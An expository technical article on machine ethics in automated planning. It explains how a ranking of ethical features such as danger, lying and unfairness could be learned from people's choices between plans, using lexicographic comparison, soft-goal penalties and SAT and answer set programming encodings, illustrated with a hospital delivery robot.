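# Learning a ranking of ethical features from people's choices between plans

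## What is a ranking of ethical features, and why learn it from people?

A ranking of ethical features orders the morally relevant properties of a plan by priority. It is used in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a sequence of actions for a machine such as a robot or vehicle. Planners often find several plans that reach the same goal but may differ morally. For example, one plan may put a bystander at risk, while another depends on a lie. A planner can use the ranking to choose between them. A designer can write the ranking by hand, or a program can infer it from people's choices between pairs of plans.

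### Plans, features and ranks

"Plan" has an exact meaning in this field, and Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru (2020), in *Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, give the usual one. A state assigns a value to every variable that describes the world, such as where the robot is or whether a door is open. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the machine can take it, and effects, which are the values it changes. Write s₀ for the starting state, s\* for the goal (the values that must hold at the end) and succ(a, s) for the state that results from taking action a in state s. A sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ is then a plan if each action is possible when its turn comes and

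s\* ⊆ succ(aₙ, … succ(a₂, succ(a₁, s₀))).

In other words, carrying out the actions in order leads to a state where the goal holds. The definition includes no ethical criteria, so any sequence that reaches such a state counts.

For example, a hospital robot might have to deliver medicine to a patient on an upper floor before the next dose is due. It can speed through a busy ward, which endangers people. It can jump the queue for the lift, which is unfair to whoever is waiting. Or it can lie about its clearance to get through a restricted door. All three plans deliver the medicine on time, so the ordinary definition gives no reason to prefer one.

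Danger, unfairness and lying are ethical features of these plans, and all three count against a plan that has them. Features can also count in a plan's favour, as relieving someone's pain would. An ethical rule states the conditions under which a plan acquires a feature. For the robot, one rule might be that a plan acquires danger if the robot moves faster than walking pace while there are people in the corridor. Such rules are hard to write. Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, point out that even "don't lie" is not specified in terms of machine movements, so the machine would have to work out which acts of communication amount to lying in a given context. A ranking of features assumes that the rules for assigning them have already been worked out.

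A rank is a number that gives a feature's priority, and a higher number means a more important feature. Suppose danger has rank 3, lying rank 2 and unfairness rank 1. Ranks of 90, 7 and 2 would make the same ranking, because only the order matters. Two features may share a rank. If lying and unfairness both have rank 1, neither takes priority over the other. Mathematicians call an ordering that allows ties a weak order.

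The evidence for a ranking is a set of opinions. Each opinion records a person's choice between two plans, or their judgment that the two are equally good. For example, if a nurse would rather the robot jump the queue than speed past the beds, her opinion suggests that she ranks danger above unfairness, but it doesn't show where she ranks lying.

### Order without amounts

Ordinal information gives only the order of features, as in "danger matters more than lying", while cardinal information also gives how much more one matters, as in "danger matters four times as much as lying". Greene and colleagues make the same distinction between qualitative preferences, which people express by comparing options in pairs, and quantitative preferences, which attach degrees or weights to options. Artificial intelligence has separate formal tools for each kind.

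The early work on ethical planning used amounts. In the slides of their 2020 talk, Jedwabny and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must take its passengers to a hospital, either by a slow side road or by a highway with a toll. At the toll the car has to present its identity. If it presents its own, it incurs a fine; if it presents a false one, it avoids the fine by lying. The designer assigns a utility, a number for how good or bad something is, to each outcome: 10 for reaching the hospital, 5 for taking the highway, −6 for the fine and −2 for the lie. The totals are

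- side road: 10
- highway, honest, with the fine: 10 + 5 − 6 = 9
- highway, with the lie: 10 + 5 − 2 = 13

The third plan, which involves lying, scores highest, but the model also contains a norm that prohibits lying. With that plan ruled out, the side road beats the honest highway plan by one point. If the fine were −4 instead of −6, the honest highway plan would score 11 and the car would take the highway instead. The choice of plan therefore depends on the exact size of the fine, and it is hard to see what would make −6 right and −4 wrong.

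Probably the best reason for a designer to want only the order is that people can often tell which of two things is worse without being able to say by what factor, and their choices don't show the factor either. The nurse's preference for queue-jumping over speeding fits a designer's guess that danger is four times as bad as unfairness, but it fits a factor of 1.1 or 1,000 just as well. A hospital's ethics committee could also read a ranking, and object to it, within a minute.

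In their 2020 paper, Jedwabny and colleagues already allowed any total order over sets of consequences, and treated utilities as one practical way of producing it. But such an order gets large quickly. With ten features that a plan either has or lacks, somebody would have to order 1,024 combinations, whereas ranking the features themselves takes ten numbers.

A ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than another, and some choices depend on that. Suppose the robot must choose between one dangerous dash and a slower route on which it jumps five queues. If danger weighs 4 and each queue-jump weighs 1, the five queue-jumps are worse, 5 against 4. If danger weighs 6, the dash is worse. Danger matters more than unfairness under both sets of weights, so the ranking alone cannot settle the case without a rule for comparing plans. The usual rule here is lexicographic comparison, which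 compares the plans at the highest rank first and looks at a lower rank only if they tie. Under that rule, no number of queue-jumps is as bad as one dangerous dash. This is a moral commitment that the ranking doesn't imply. Someone could sincerely hold that danger matters more than unfairness and still object to a robot that barges past forty people to avoid a very small risk to one.

Some researchers want to keep compensation, which means letting enough of a less important feature outweigh a more important one. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit start from a philosophical picture in which reasons for and against an action go into the two pans of a scale. In one of their examples, you have promised your mother to eat a piece of cake yourself, but your hungry niece, who stole a toy earlier in the day, is watching. Her hunger is a reason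 of weight 3 for giving her the cake, the pleasure she would take in it adds 2, and the theft is a reason of weight 3 against. They stipulate these figures to illustrate the model. To learn weights, they use a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that breeds and selects candidate solutions, on cases in which the right answer is already known. With such weights, two reasons of weight 2 can together beat one of weight 3. The weights therefore hold more information than a ranking, but learning them requires more from the data, because the cases must determine amounts as well as an order.

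### Why ask people at all

If a programmer typed in the ranks herself, which would take a minute for three features, the robot would follow her priorities. If she thought a false clearance was trivial, the robot would lie to get through restricted doors in every hospital that bought it, and neither the patients nor the staff would have had a say. Her training doesn't make her better than a nurse at judging whether lying is worse than queue-jumping.

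It is less clear who should decide. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), lists the choice of decision-maker among the open questions and sorts existing collections of moral examples into those from experts and those from surveys of the public. Awad, Anderson and colleagues argue that the public should decide where values conflict. They propose writing vignettes (short descriptions of cases) that each pose a choice between values, collecting people's answers, and using machine learning to extract the principles implied by the answers. Those principles can then serve as policy statements and as rules for autonomous systems. A ranking is about the simplest principle this method could extract.

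Asking people about plans instead of asking for the ranking directly also has a practical advantage, because the approach assumes, plausibly, that people find concrete questions easier to answer. A nurse who is asked whether honesty is more important than fairness will reasonably want to know which lie and which queue are involved. She can answer if she is asked whether the robot should give a false clearance at this door or go ahead of these three people at the lift. Greene and colleagues give some indirect support for this assumption. They note that strictly applying a general moral rule sometimes produces an outcome that nobody can accept, and that sometimes the rules don't cover a situation because the people who wrote them did not foresee it. A person comparing two actual plans can notice both problems in advance.

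However, the detail that lets people answer the question can also mislead the program. The nurse may have chosen the lift because one of the three people waiting was a colleague on a coffee break, but the program still records a preference for unfairness over lying.

### Between written rules and learned behaviour

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that make morally acceptable decisions, have long divided their methods into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down system starts from principles that its designers encode. Alcaraz and colleagues cite a 2007 attempt to write the "laws" of different ethical systems in a logic programming language. You can read such a system and see why it made a decision, but its designers have to foresee every way context might matter. A bottom-up system learns from data. The best-known example is Delphi, a neural network whose developers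 trained it on moral judgements in everyday language. Alcaraz and colleagues say Delphi generalises impressively to new situations, but they criticise bottom-up methods in general because it is hard to tell what moral information the systems have learned.

Learning a ranking is partly top-down, because people write the features and the ethical rules in advance, and partly bottom-up, because the program learns only the order of the features from people's choices. This approach is usually called "hybrid", though Zhong and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that the line between bottom-up and hybrid is partly a matter of interpretation. An early hybrid, GenEth, learned general principles from ethicists' verdicts on dilemmas.

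The learned part of such a system is easy to read because it is only a ranking, such as "danger, then lying, then unfairness." But the system keeps the main weakness of top-down methods, which is that it can only rank features someone has listed. If nobody listed privacy, and the robot's fastest route runs through a room where a doctor is examining a patient, the program cannot add privacy to the ranking, however many opinions it collects. It will either attribute people's reluctance about that route to the features it has or fail to explain it.

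### Where the method comes from

Ethical planning is a young field. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel observed that machine ethics had traditionally formulated its principles to judge single actions, and showed how to extend the judgement to whole plans. In their 2020 work, Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru focused mainly on explanation. They expressed the planning problem and its utilities in answer set programming (ASP) because researchers had already developed ways to explain why an ASP solver reaches a given conclusion. ASP is a logic programming method in which a solver returns every set of facts that satisfies the stated rules.

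*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021) introduced features, preferences among them, and the ethical rule, which it presented as a way to capture and combine several ethical theories. It also showed how to translate a planning problem with ethical rules into one with soft goals, which are goals that a planner may leave unmet for a stated penalty. This is useful in practice because existing planners can already handle soft goals. The fullest account of the framework is Jedwabny's doctoral thesis at the University of Montpellier, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (2022). Independently, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues combined a logic for statements about time with lexicographic preferences in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), so that a robot could assess plans by its values as well as its desires.

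Zhong, Song and Pagnucco (2025) used the thesis's work in *Principles2Plan*, a prototype that adds a large language model. The user supplies a planning problem and some high-level principles, such as beneficence or privacy, and the model drafts ethical rules with positive and negative features. The user corrects the rules and gives each feature a significance level from 1 to 5. The language model then writes the rules in PDDL-Ethical, the thesis's extension of the standard planning language. A conventional planner produces a plan, and the screen shows it next to the plan the planner would have produced without the rules. The group's *Machine Ethics* page reports a test of the underlying pipeline on nine scenarios. The drafted rules scored 0.82 on an automatic measure of text similarity, and code generation succeeded in 82.2% of cases with minimal manual edits. The test did not evaluate the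 priorities, because the user sets them by hand.

A learner would supply that level from 1 to 5, which is otherwise set by hand. Principles2Plan has no such learner, and the abstract of the 2021 paper describes modelling preferences among features but doesn't mention inferring them from people's choices. But we can reconstruct how a learner would work from general research on preference learning, which studies how to infer people's preferences from their choices.

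### What goes in, what comes out, and what has to be true

The learner needs a list of features, each marked as counting for or against a plan, and a set of ethical rules that determine which features each plan has. It also needs pairs of plans, with at least one opinion on each pair. It returns a rank for every feature, or several alternative rankings if more than one fits the opinions. For the hospital robot, the input might be a few dozen choices by ward staff, and the output might be three numbers.

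Those numbers are meaningful only if the features cover what people care about in the plans and the rules attach those features correctly. People must also choose roughly in line with lexicographic comparison. If they let many small wrongs outweigh a large one, the learner will either treat their answers as contradictory or fit a ranking that they would reject. Their answers must also agree well enough, both within one person and across a group, for a single ranking to represent them.

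The ranking must also stay the same across situations. Zhong and colleagues give an example that seems to require a changing ranking: an unauthorised shortcut may be justified when a passenger urgently needs a doctor, but wrong on a leisure trip. A fixed ranking can handle this if the rules give the shortcut the feature "helps someone in medical need" only when the passenger is ill. But if the priorities themselves change, so that lying matters more than unfairness in the pharmacy and less in the emergency department, then no single ranking is correct, however many opinions are collected.

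## How does a ranking decide between two plans?

Lexicographic comparison chooses between two plans based on the highest rank at which they differ. A designer still has to settle some details, such as whether two lies are worse than one, and these choices can change which plan the robot carries out.

### From a plan to a verdict

The abstract of *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* gives no formula for comparing plans, so the definition below is a reconstruction. Its positive and negative features come from PDDL-Ethical, the language of Jedwabny's thesis, and its level-by-level comparison comes from Grandi and colleagues. It also assumes that a feature counts each time it occurs and that features of the same rank are added together.

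Suppose the hospital robot has the danger rule from before and two more. A plan acquires lying whenever the robot presents a clearance it doesn't hold, and unfairness whenever it enters a lift ahead of someone who was already waiting. The planning model specifies the effects of every action, so the program can calculate the state after each step without moving the robot. It checks all three rules at every step and records a feature each time a rule's conditions hold. For three routes to the patient, the record might be:

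| Plan | Danger (rank 3) | Lying (rank 2) | Unfairness (rank 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward plan: speed through the ward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-door plan: false clearance at two doors | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Lift plan: false clearance at one door, then jump the lift queue | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Write r(f) for the rank of feature f and n(f, π) for the number of times plan π acquires it. Let σ(f) be +1 if f counts in a plan's favour and −1 if it counts against. The score of π at rank k is

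Sₖ(π) = Σ σ(f) · n(f, π), summed over the features f with r(f) = k.

Plan π is better than plan π′ if there is a rank k such that

Sₖ(π) > Sₖ(π′), and Sⱼ(π) = Sⱼ(π′) for every rank j > k.

If the scores are equal at every rank, the plans are equally good.

The ward plan scores (−1, 0, 0), the two-door plan (0, −2, 0) and the lift plan (0, −1, −1), with the highest rank first. The ward plan loses to both of the others at rank 3. The two-door plan and the lift plan tie at that rank, and the lift plan wins at rank 2 because it involves one lie instead of two. The program stops there, so it doesn't consider the queue-jump at rank 1.

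To get from pairs to a decision, we can use Jedwabny and colleagues' 2020 definition, which permits an action if no other possible action has better consequences. Applied to plans, this definition permits only the lift plan, which still contains a lie. A ranking by itself forbids nothing, so if every available plan involves lying, the robot will lie, however high lying ranks, unless the designer separately prohibits it.

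The method makes decisions easy to explain. Grandi and colleagues point out that under lexicographic comparison, a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. If a nurse asks why the robot didn't take the ward route, "because it was dangerous" is the complete answer. With a weighted sum, the answer would have to include every term.

When two features share a rank, each instance of one counts as much as each instance of the other. If lying and unfairness both had rank 1, the two-door plan and the lift plan would each score −2 at that rank, and they would tie. The designer may only have meant that neither feature takes priority, but the definition treats one lie as exactly as bad as one queue-jump, which is a claim about amounts that a ranking was supposed to avoid. If comforting a patient, a positive feature, had the same rank as lying, one comforted patient would cancel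 one lie. A designer who objects to that would have to give the two features different ranks or compare harms before benefits.

### Counting features or noting their presence

Now suppose the program notes only whether a plan has a feature, not how often. The two-door plan and the lift plan both involve lying, so they tie at rank 2. Only the lift plan also involves unfairness, so the two-door plan wins. This reverses the earlier verdict, although the ranking and the plans haven't changed.

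If the program only notes whether a plan contains a lie, further lies make the plan no worse, and the robot has no ethical reason to stop at one. Counting lies avoids this, but it makes the verdict depend on how somebody worded the rules. Suppose the robot prints one false badge and uses it at two doors. It has lied twice under a rule that applies at each door, but only once under a rule that applies when it prints the badge. I doubt that most ward staff have a settled view on which is right, yet under counting the answer decides which route the robot takes.

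The choice of method also affects what a program can learn from people. Suppose a nurse prefers the two-door plan, which contains two lies, to the lift plan, which contains one lie and a queue-jump. Under counting, the two-door plan has an extra lie and the lift plan has a queue-jump, so her choice implies that unfairness outranks lying. If the program records only whether each feature is present, the plans differ only in unfairness. Her choice then shows that she minds queue-jumping, which the program already assumed, but not where unfairness ranks.

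### Translating a ranking for an ordinary planner

Besides a way to compare finished plans, the robot needs a program that finds good ones. Existing planners can do the search if the designer expresses the ranking in a form they accept. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) describes PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, as the de facto standard input language for planners. A PDDL model consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file, which defines a specific scenario to solve. Any planner that complies with the standard can read both files, so a designer who translates ethical rules into standard PDDL doesn't have to build a new planner.

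The 2021 paper's abstract doesn't give the steps of its translation into soft goals, but a simple version would work as follows:

1. Add a variable for each feature, such as "lied", which is false at the start.
2. Give each relevant action an extra effect that makes "lied" true if the conditions of the lying rule hold.
3. Add a soft goal that "lied" is still false at the end, with a penalty for missing it. For a positive feature, make the soft goal that its variable is true.

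The planner then looks for a plan that reaches the ordinary goal with the smallest total penalty.

Some planners handle action costs but not soft goals, a problem that *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner, 2014) addresses. The usual method adds two bookkeeping actions for each soft goal and requires the planner to take one of them at the end of the plan. One has zero cost and is possible only if the soft goal holds. The other has a cost equal to the penalty and is possible only if the soft goal fails. The robot never performs either action, but their costs guide the planner's search.

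For this to work, the penalties have to reproduce the ranking. If each of the three features can occur at most once, costs of 4 for danger, 2 for lying and 1 for unfairness are enough. The worst that a plan can do without danger is to lie and jump a queue, which costs 3, and that is still less than 4. If each feature can occur twice, the same costs fail, because two lies cost 4, as much as one danger. Costs of 9, 3 and 1 work, since two lies and two queue-jumps come to 8. For the three plans above, the totals are:

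| Plan | Presence only, costs 4, 2, 1 | Counting, costs 4, 2, 1 | Counting, costs 9, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward plan | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Two-door plan | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Lift plan | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the middle column, the ward plan and the two-door plan tie, although danger outranks lying. If the two-door plan also included a queue-jump, its total would be 5, and the planner would prefer the ward plan, which endangers people.

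In general, the cost at each rank has to exceed the most that all the lower ranks together can contribute. Write wₖ for the cost at rank k and Nⱼ for the largest possible difference between two plans' scores at rank j. The requirement is

wₖ > Σ Nⱼ · wⱼ, summed over all ranks j < k.

If two plans' counts at each rank can differ by up to m, the smallest whole-number penalties that work are 1, m + 1, (m + 1)² and so on. With ten ranks and up to 20 occurrences at each, the top penalty is 21⁹, or about 794 billion, which is too large for a 32-bit integer. If there is no limit on how often a feature can occur, no finite penalties work, because enough queue-jumps will eventually add up to a larger penalty than one danger. A designer can set a limit by capping the length of a plan.

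The costs shouldn't be read as moral weights. In the table above, the cost of danger is nine times that of unfairness only because each feature can occur up to twice. Raising the limit to three would make it 16 times as large, without any change in anyone's moral views.

Ethical costs must also outweigh ordinary ones. Suppose the planner also minimises the number of steps, each step costs 1, and no plan has more than 50 steps. With an unfairness cost of 1, the robot would jump a queue to save two steps. Multiplying the ethical costs by 51 raises them to 459, 153 and 51, which prevents this. The number of steps then only breaks ties between plans that are ethically equal.

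A soft goal either holds at the end or doesn't, so the translation above also records only whether the robot lied, not how many times. To count lies, a designer has to either add variables such as "lied twice", each with its own penalty, or penalize the robot each time it lies. Penalizing each occurrence works for harms, but rewarding each occurrence of a benefit could lead the robot to comfort the same patient again and again and never deliver the medicine.

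### When the goal is also in the ranking

The ranking leaves out the robot's ordinary goal. The program compares only plans that deliver the medicine, so it can never choose a plan that abandons the delivery. Grandi and colleagues remove this restriction by ranking the robot's goals in the same list as its values.

They write both as formulas of linear temporal logic, whose operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". A value can be "the robot is never dangerous", or it can depend on the order of events, such as closing an outside door straight after opening it in cold weather. The designer sorts the values into levels. Level 1 is the most important, so levels are numbered in the opposite direction from ranks.

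An example shows why levels are necessary. Suppose a robot has two values, not killing humans and not leaving the door open, and can satisfy only one of them. If the designer asks for a plan that satisfies as many values as possible, the robot may choose either plan, since each satisfies one value. If the designer puts the door on a lower level, the robot will leave the door open rather than kill someone.

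Their main example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Level 1 contains "never dangerous" and level 2 "never annoying". The robot's desires are to arrive and to arrive without delay. A setting called the degree of morality fixes where the desires go in the list:

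- At degree 3, the desires come below both values, and the robot asks.
- At degree 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to surgery, they come between the two values. Away from the theatre, the robot sounds the horn.
- Near the theatre, it asks at either degree, because the horn would violate level 1.

Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3, since at degree 1 its desires would override safety. Changing the degree is a controlled way to vary priorities with the situation, but it moves only the desires within the ranking, so it can't make annoyance matter more than danger on some wards and less on others. The setting also allows the robot to refuse a job. If the person ignored every request and sounding the horn was the only way to get through near the theatre, the robot would stay where it was, whereas an ordinary planner with a fixed delivery goal would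 sound the horn.

The framework includes two ways to compare plans at a given level of the ranking. Counting favours the plan that satisfies more features at that level. Inclusion favours a plan only if it satisfies every feature the other plan does and at least one more. Suppose honesty, fairness and privacy are all on one level, and one plan satisfies honesty and fairness while another satisfies only privacy. Counting favours the first plan. Inclusion leaves the choice undecided, without going on to lower levels, because neither plan satisfies everything the other does. Inclusion avoids treating features of the same rank as interchangeable, which counting does implicitly, but it leaves more cases undecided.

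Even the counting version counts each value only once, so ten blasts of the horn violate "never annoying" no more than one does. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that people can satisfy to different degrees.

Grandi and colleagues also prove that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows manageably with the size of the problem. The program works out the sequence of states for each plan and checks each formula against it. They prove that deciding whether a better plan exists, up to a given length, is PSPACE-complete. Problems in this class need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an impractical amount of time. Ordinary planning is in the same class, so adding ranked values doesn't put planning in a harder class, but it doesn't make the search easier either. They accept that a real robot may often have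 no guarantee that its plan is the best available. Even if every comparison made with the ranking is correct, the robot can still choose a poor plan because the planner never found the better one.

### Leaving some features unranked

Giving every feature a number requires deciding how each pair of features compares in priority. *Différentiation des modalités du Bien* (Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot, 2023) drops this requirement by using a strict partial order, in which a designer declares some values superior to others and may leave any pair unranked.

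In one example, a doctor can either treat a patient or hand out chocolate to eleven others. Treatment scores 10 for human life, and the chocolate scores 1 for each person's pleasure. If the doctor adds up the scores, chocolate scores higher, 11 to 10. Under the Pareto principle, one action is better than another only if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, so neither action is better here. Once the designer declares life superior to pleasure, treatment is better, even if eleven thousand patients would get chocolate.

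Under their general rule, action o is better than action o′ if o is better on at least one value and, for every value y on which o is worse, o is better on some value superior to y. They prove that two actions are never each better than the other and that the preferences never form a cycle. The rule reduces to the Pareto principle if the designer declares no value superior to another, and to ordinary lexicographic comparison if the designer ranks every pair of values.

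Suppose that, for the hospital robot, danger outranks lying, lying outranks unfairness, and nobody has decided where privacy ranks. A fourth route runs through an examination room and breaches a patient's privacy once. It is better than the lift plan on lying and unfairness but worse on privacy. Nothing outranks privacy, so neither plan ranks above the other. The examination-room route still beats a route that breaches privacy once and also involves a lie, because the route with the lie is worse on lying and no better on any other feature. A partial order can therefore rule out some plans without settling where privacy ranks, but the robot needs another way to choose among the rest, such as asking a member of staff.

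Numerical ranks cannot leave privacy unranked against both danger and lying when danger outranks lying. If privacy gets the same rank as danger, it outranks lying, and if it gets the same rank as lying, danger outranks it. Any other number also places it above or below at least one of them. A set of alternative rankings can leave the comparisons open. It follows from the definitions that the partial order ranks one plan above another exactly when every complete ranking without ties that is consistent with the declared superiorities does the same. A few dozen choices will often leave a learner with several possible rankings. If it keeps all of them and acts only where they agree, it never has to give privacy an arbitrary rank.

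Gervois and colleagues call it a strong assumption that no number of lesser values can outweigh a superior one. With their scores, a difference of 0.01 on human life would outweigh any amount of chocolate. Yes-or-no features avoid such tiny differences in score, but the same problem arises at the thresholds in the ethical rules. If danger begins at 5 km/h, a plan at 5.1 km/h loses to a plan at 4.9 km/h that includes six lies. Choosing the threshold may affect the robot's behaviour more than ranking the features does, and I'd guess the threshold usually gets much less discussion.

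### Stating ranks and inferring them

Users of Principles2Plan state the priorities directly, as levels from 1 to 5. The system shows the language model's reasons for each rule it drafted, which helps users spot rules that don't fit the situation. Zhong and colleagues provide sample problems about autonomous vehicles, care for the elderly, and firefighting and rescue. A program converts the finished PDDL-Ethical code into standard PDDL with action costs, using the method from Jedwabny's thesis, and the general-purpose planner Fast Downward then finds the plan.

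The paper doesn't explain how a level becomes a cost. If level 5 has a cost of 5 and level 1 has a cost of 1, six minor wrongs outweigh one grave one, and the levels work as weights. If the costs are spaced widely enough, as in the arithmetic above, the levels work as ranks. Users who click "5" for danger and "1" for unfairness could reasonably expect either. With only five levels, anyone who has more than five features must also put some of them at the same level, even if they don't think those features are equally important.

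Stating levels is quick, requires no data on people's choices, and works whether or not people choose lexicographically. But users have to judge the features in the abstract, and their levels are hard to compare because a cautious user may give everything a 4 or 5 while another uses the whole scale. Asking users to choose between two specific routes avoids both problems.

It is also unclear who could use the current prototype. Users review code before the system produces a plan, and Zhong and colleagues recognise that its intended users are unlikely to know PDDL. A nurse, for example, can say which of two routes she prefers without reading any code. Zhong and colleagues tested the underlying pipeline with a version of DeepSeek's R1 model and describe the results as promising but not exceptional.

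Principles2Plan already comes close to collecting choices between plans, because it shows the user the plans with and without the ethical rules side by side. But a user who dislikes the ethical plan has to change the levels by hand.

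## How are people's choices turned into constraints?

A learner would start from people's choices and look for the ranks that account for them, whereas Zhong and colleagues ask users to set levels by hand. A program writes each choice as a condition on the unknown ranks, a step called encoding, and a general-purpose solver finds the rankings that meet all the conditions.

The encoding below is a reconstruction that uses the features and ethical rules of Jedwabny's framework and the level-by-level comparison defined earlier. It does not describe his own method. In several places, it resembles published systems that learn priorities from choices in other settings, such as travel.

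The 2020 program by Jedwabny and colleagues takes utilities as given and derives verdicts on actions. A learner works in the opposite direction, receiving the verdicts as facts and inferring the priorities from them.

### From a choice to a condition on ranks

Before the solver starts, the ethical rules have already established how often each plan acquires each feature. Only the differences between the two plans matter for an opinion. Suppose someone chose plan p over plan q. With σ(f) and n(f, p) defined as before, the gain on feature f is

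g(f) = σ(f) · (n(f, p) − n(f, q)).

A positive gain means the chosen plan does better on that feature. Suppose a nurse chooses the lift plan, which involves lying and jumping the queue, over speeding through the ward. The gains are +1 for danger, −1 for lying and −1 for unfairness.

The difference between the plans' scores at a rank is the sum of the gains of the features at that rank. A ranking fits the choice if the chosen plan is ahead at some rank and the gains cancel out at every higher rank. The nurse's choice fits only rankings with danger alone at the top. If lying ranked above danger, the lie would count against her plan before danger was considered. If lying shared the top rank with danger, the two would cancel out, and her plan would lose because of the queue-jump.

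The constraint depends only on the differences between the two plans. If someone prefers the two-door plan to the lift plan, the gains are −1 for lying and +1 for unfairness. Preferring a single lie to a single queue-jump produces the same gains, so the solver gets the same constraint. This assumes that a second lie is as bad as the first. Someone who thinks one more lie hardly matters once the robot has already lied might make the first choice but not the second.

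The counts also affect how much we can infer from a choice. If someone prefers one lie to two queue-jumps, the gains are −1 for lying and +2 for unfairness. This rules out lying ranking above unfairness, but unfairness could rank higher or the two could share a rank, since two queue-jumps would then outweigh one lie.

### The constraints

A ranking of n features never needs more than n ranks, so the possible ranks are 1 to n. For each feature f and rank r, the encoding has a variable x(f, r), which is true if f has rank r. For each opinion o that one plan is better, and each rank k, it has a second variable w(o, k), which can be true only if rank k decides the comparison in favour of the chosen plan. Write gₒ(f) for the gain on f in opinion o. The constraints are:

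1. For every feature f, exactly one of x(f, 1), …, x(f, n) is true.
2. For every feature f and rank r > 1, if x(f, r) is true, then x(h, r − 1) is true for some feature h.
3. For every opinion o that one plan is better, at least one of w(o, 1), …, w(o, n) is true.
4. If w(o, k) is true, then Σ gₒ(f) · x(f, k) ≥ 1, summed over all features.
5. If w(o, k) is true, then Σ gₒ(f) · x(f, j) = 0 for every rank j > k.
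6. For every opinion o that two plans are equally good, Σ gₒ(f) · x(f, r) = 0 for every rank r.

In the sums, a true variable counts as 1 and a false one as 0. The gains are fixed numbers, so the solver never has to plan.

A SAT solver, which looks for true and false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, usually accepts only clauses. A clause is a list of variables or negated variables, at least one of which must hold. The sums therefore need a further translation. Take a nurse who would rather the robot jump a queue than speed past the beds. If rank 2 of 3 decides her choice, constraint 4 becomes two clauses:

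- ¬w(o, 2) ∨ x(danger, 2)
- ¬w(o, 2) ∨ ¬x(unfairness, 2)

Constraint 5 requires a tie at rank 3, so danger and unfairness must both be there or both be absent:

- ¬w(o, 2) ∨ ¬x(danger, 3) ∨ x(unfairness, 3)
- ¬w(o, 2) ∨ x(danger, 3) ∨ ¬x(unfairness, 3)

Larger counts need either longer translations or a solver that accepts sums directly. The problem is still fairly small. With ten features and 40 choices, it has 100 rank variables, 400 deciding variables and 2,240 constraints of types 3 to 5.

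Constraint 2 is there because different numbers can express the same ranking. With three features and three ranks, there are 27 ways to number the features but only 13 rankings. If no features tie, the only possible numbers are 3, 2 and 1. If danger is at the top and the other two tie below it, the numbers can be 3 and 2, 3 and 1, or 2 and 1. Constraint 2 forbids leaving a rank unused below one that is used, so only 2 and 1 remain.

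The duplicates matter if anyone counts solutions. The nurse's choice to accept a lie and a queue-jump to avoid danger is consistent with three rankings, one of which ties lying and unfairness. Without constraint 2, the solver would return five solutions, three of them the same tied ranking. Someone counting them could wrongly conclude that the evidence favours a tie.

Constraint 6 requires the gains to cancel out at every rank, so they must also add up to zero overall, whatever the ranking. Suppose a nurse judges the lift plan and the ward plan equally bad. The gains add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so no ranking fits her answer. She may well mean that a lie and a queue-jump together are about as bad as the danger. That is a reasonable judgment, but it is about amounts, which a ranking doesn't record. She may also mean that she can't decide. A program that offers "equally good" as an answer should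 offer "can't say" separately and leave "can't say" answers out of the constraints.

### The same constraints as an answer set program

ASP accepts sums directly, so the program is short. An ASP rule has the form "head :- body", and the head must be true if the body is. A rule without a body is a fact. As *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) explains, a rule without a head is a constraint, which excludes any solution in which the whole body is true. Each answer set is one possible solution, and a program may have several or none.

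The program below contains three choices by ward staff. Words that start with a capital letter are variables.

```
feature(danger; lying; unfairness).
level(1..3).                        % the possible ranks

% 1: would rather jump a queue than endanger someone
gain(1,danger,1).  gain(1,unfairness,-1).
% 2: would rather lie and jump a queue than endanger someone
gain(2,danger,1).  gain(2,lying,-1).  gain(2,unfairness,-1).
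% 3: would rather lie than jump a queue
gain(3,unfairness,1).  gain(3,lying,-1).
opinion(1..3,better).

% Every feature has exactly one rank.
1 { rank(F,R) : level(R) } 1 :- feature(F).

% If rank R is in use, so is the rank below it.
used(R) :- rank(F,R).
:- used(R), R > 1, not used(R-1).

% These rules find the ranks R where the chosen plan is ahead or tied.
ahead(O,R) :- opinion(O,_), level(R),
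              #sum { G,F : gain(O,F,G), rank(F,R) } > 0.
tied(O,R)  :- opinion(O,_), level(R),
              #sum { G,F : gain(O,F,G), rank(F,R) } = 0.

% "Better": ahead at some rank, tied at every higher rank.
explained(O) :- ahead(O,R), tied(O,S) : level(S), S > R.
:- opinion(O,better), not explained(O).

% "Equally good": tied at every rank.
:- opinion(O,equal), level(R), not tied(O,R).

#show rank/2.
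```

The line with braces makes the solver try every way of giving each feature one rank. Jedwabny and colleagues use the same construction in their 2020 program to make the vehicle take exactly one action at a time. A programmer can add a new choice by writing its gains and one more opinion fact, without changing the rules.

Copying these rules into a SAT solver as plain "if … then" statements will give wrong results. The rule for "explained" gives a condition under which a choice is explained, and the next line requires every choice to be explained. In ordinary logic, a solver could satisfy both by marking every choice as explained even when the condition isn't met, and then every ranking would pass.

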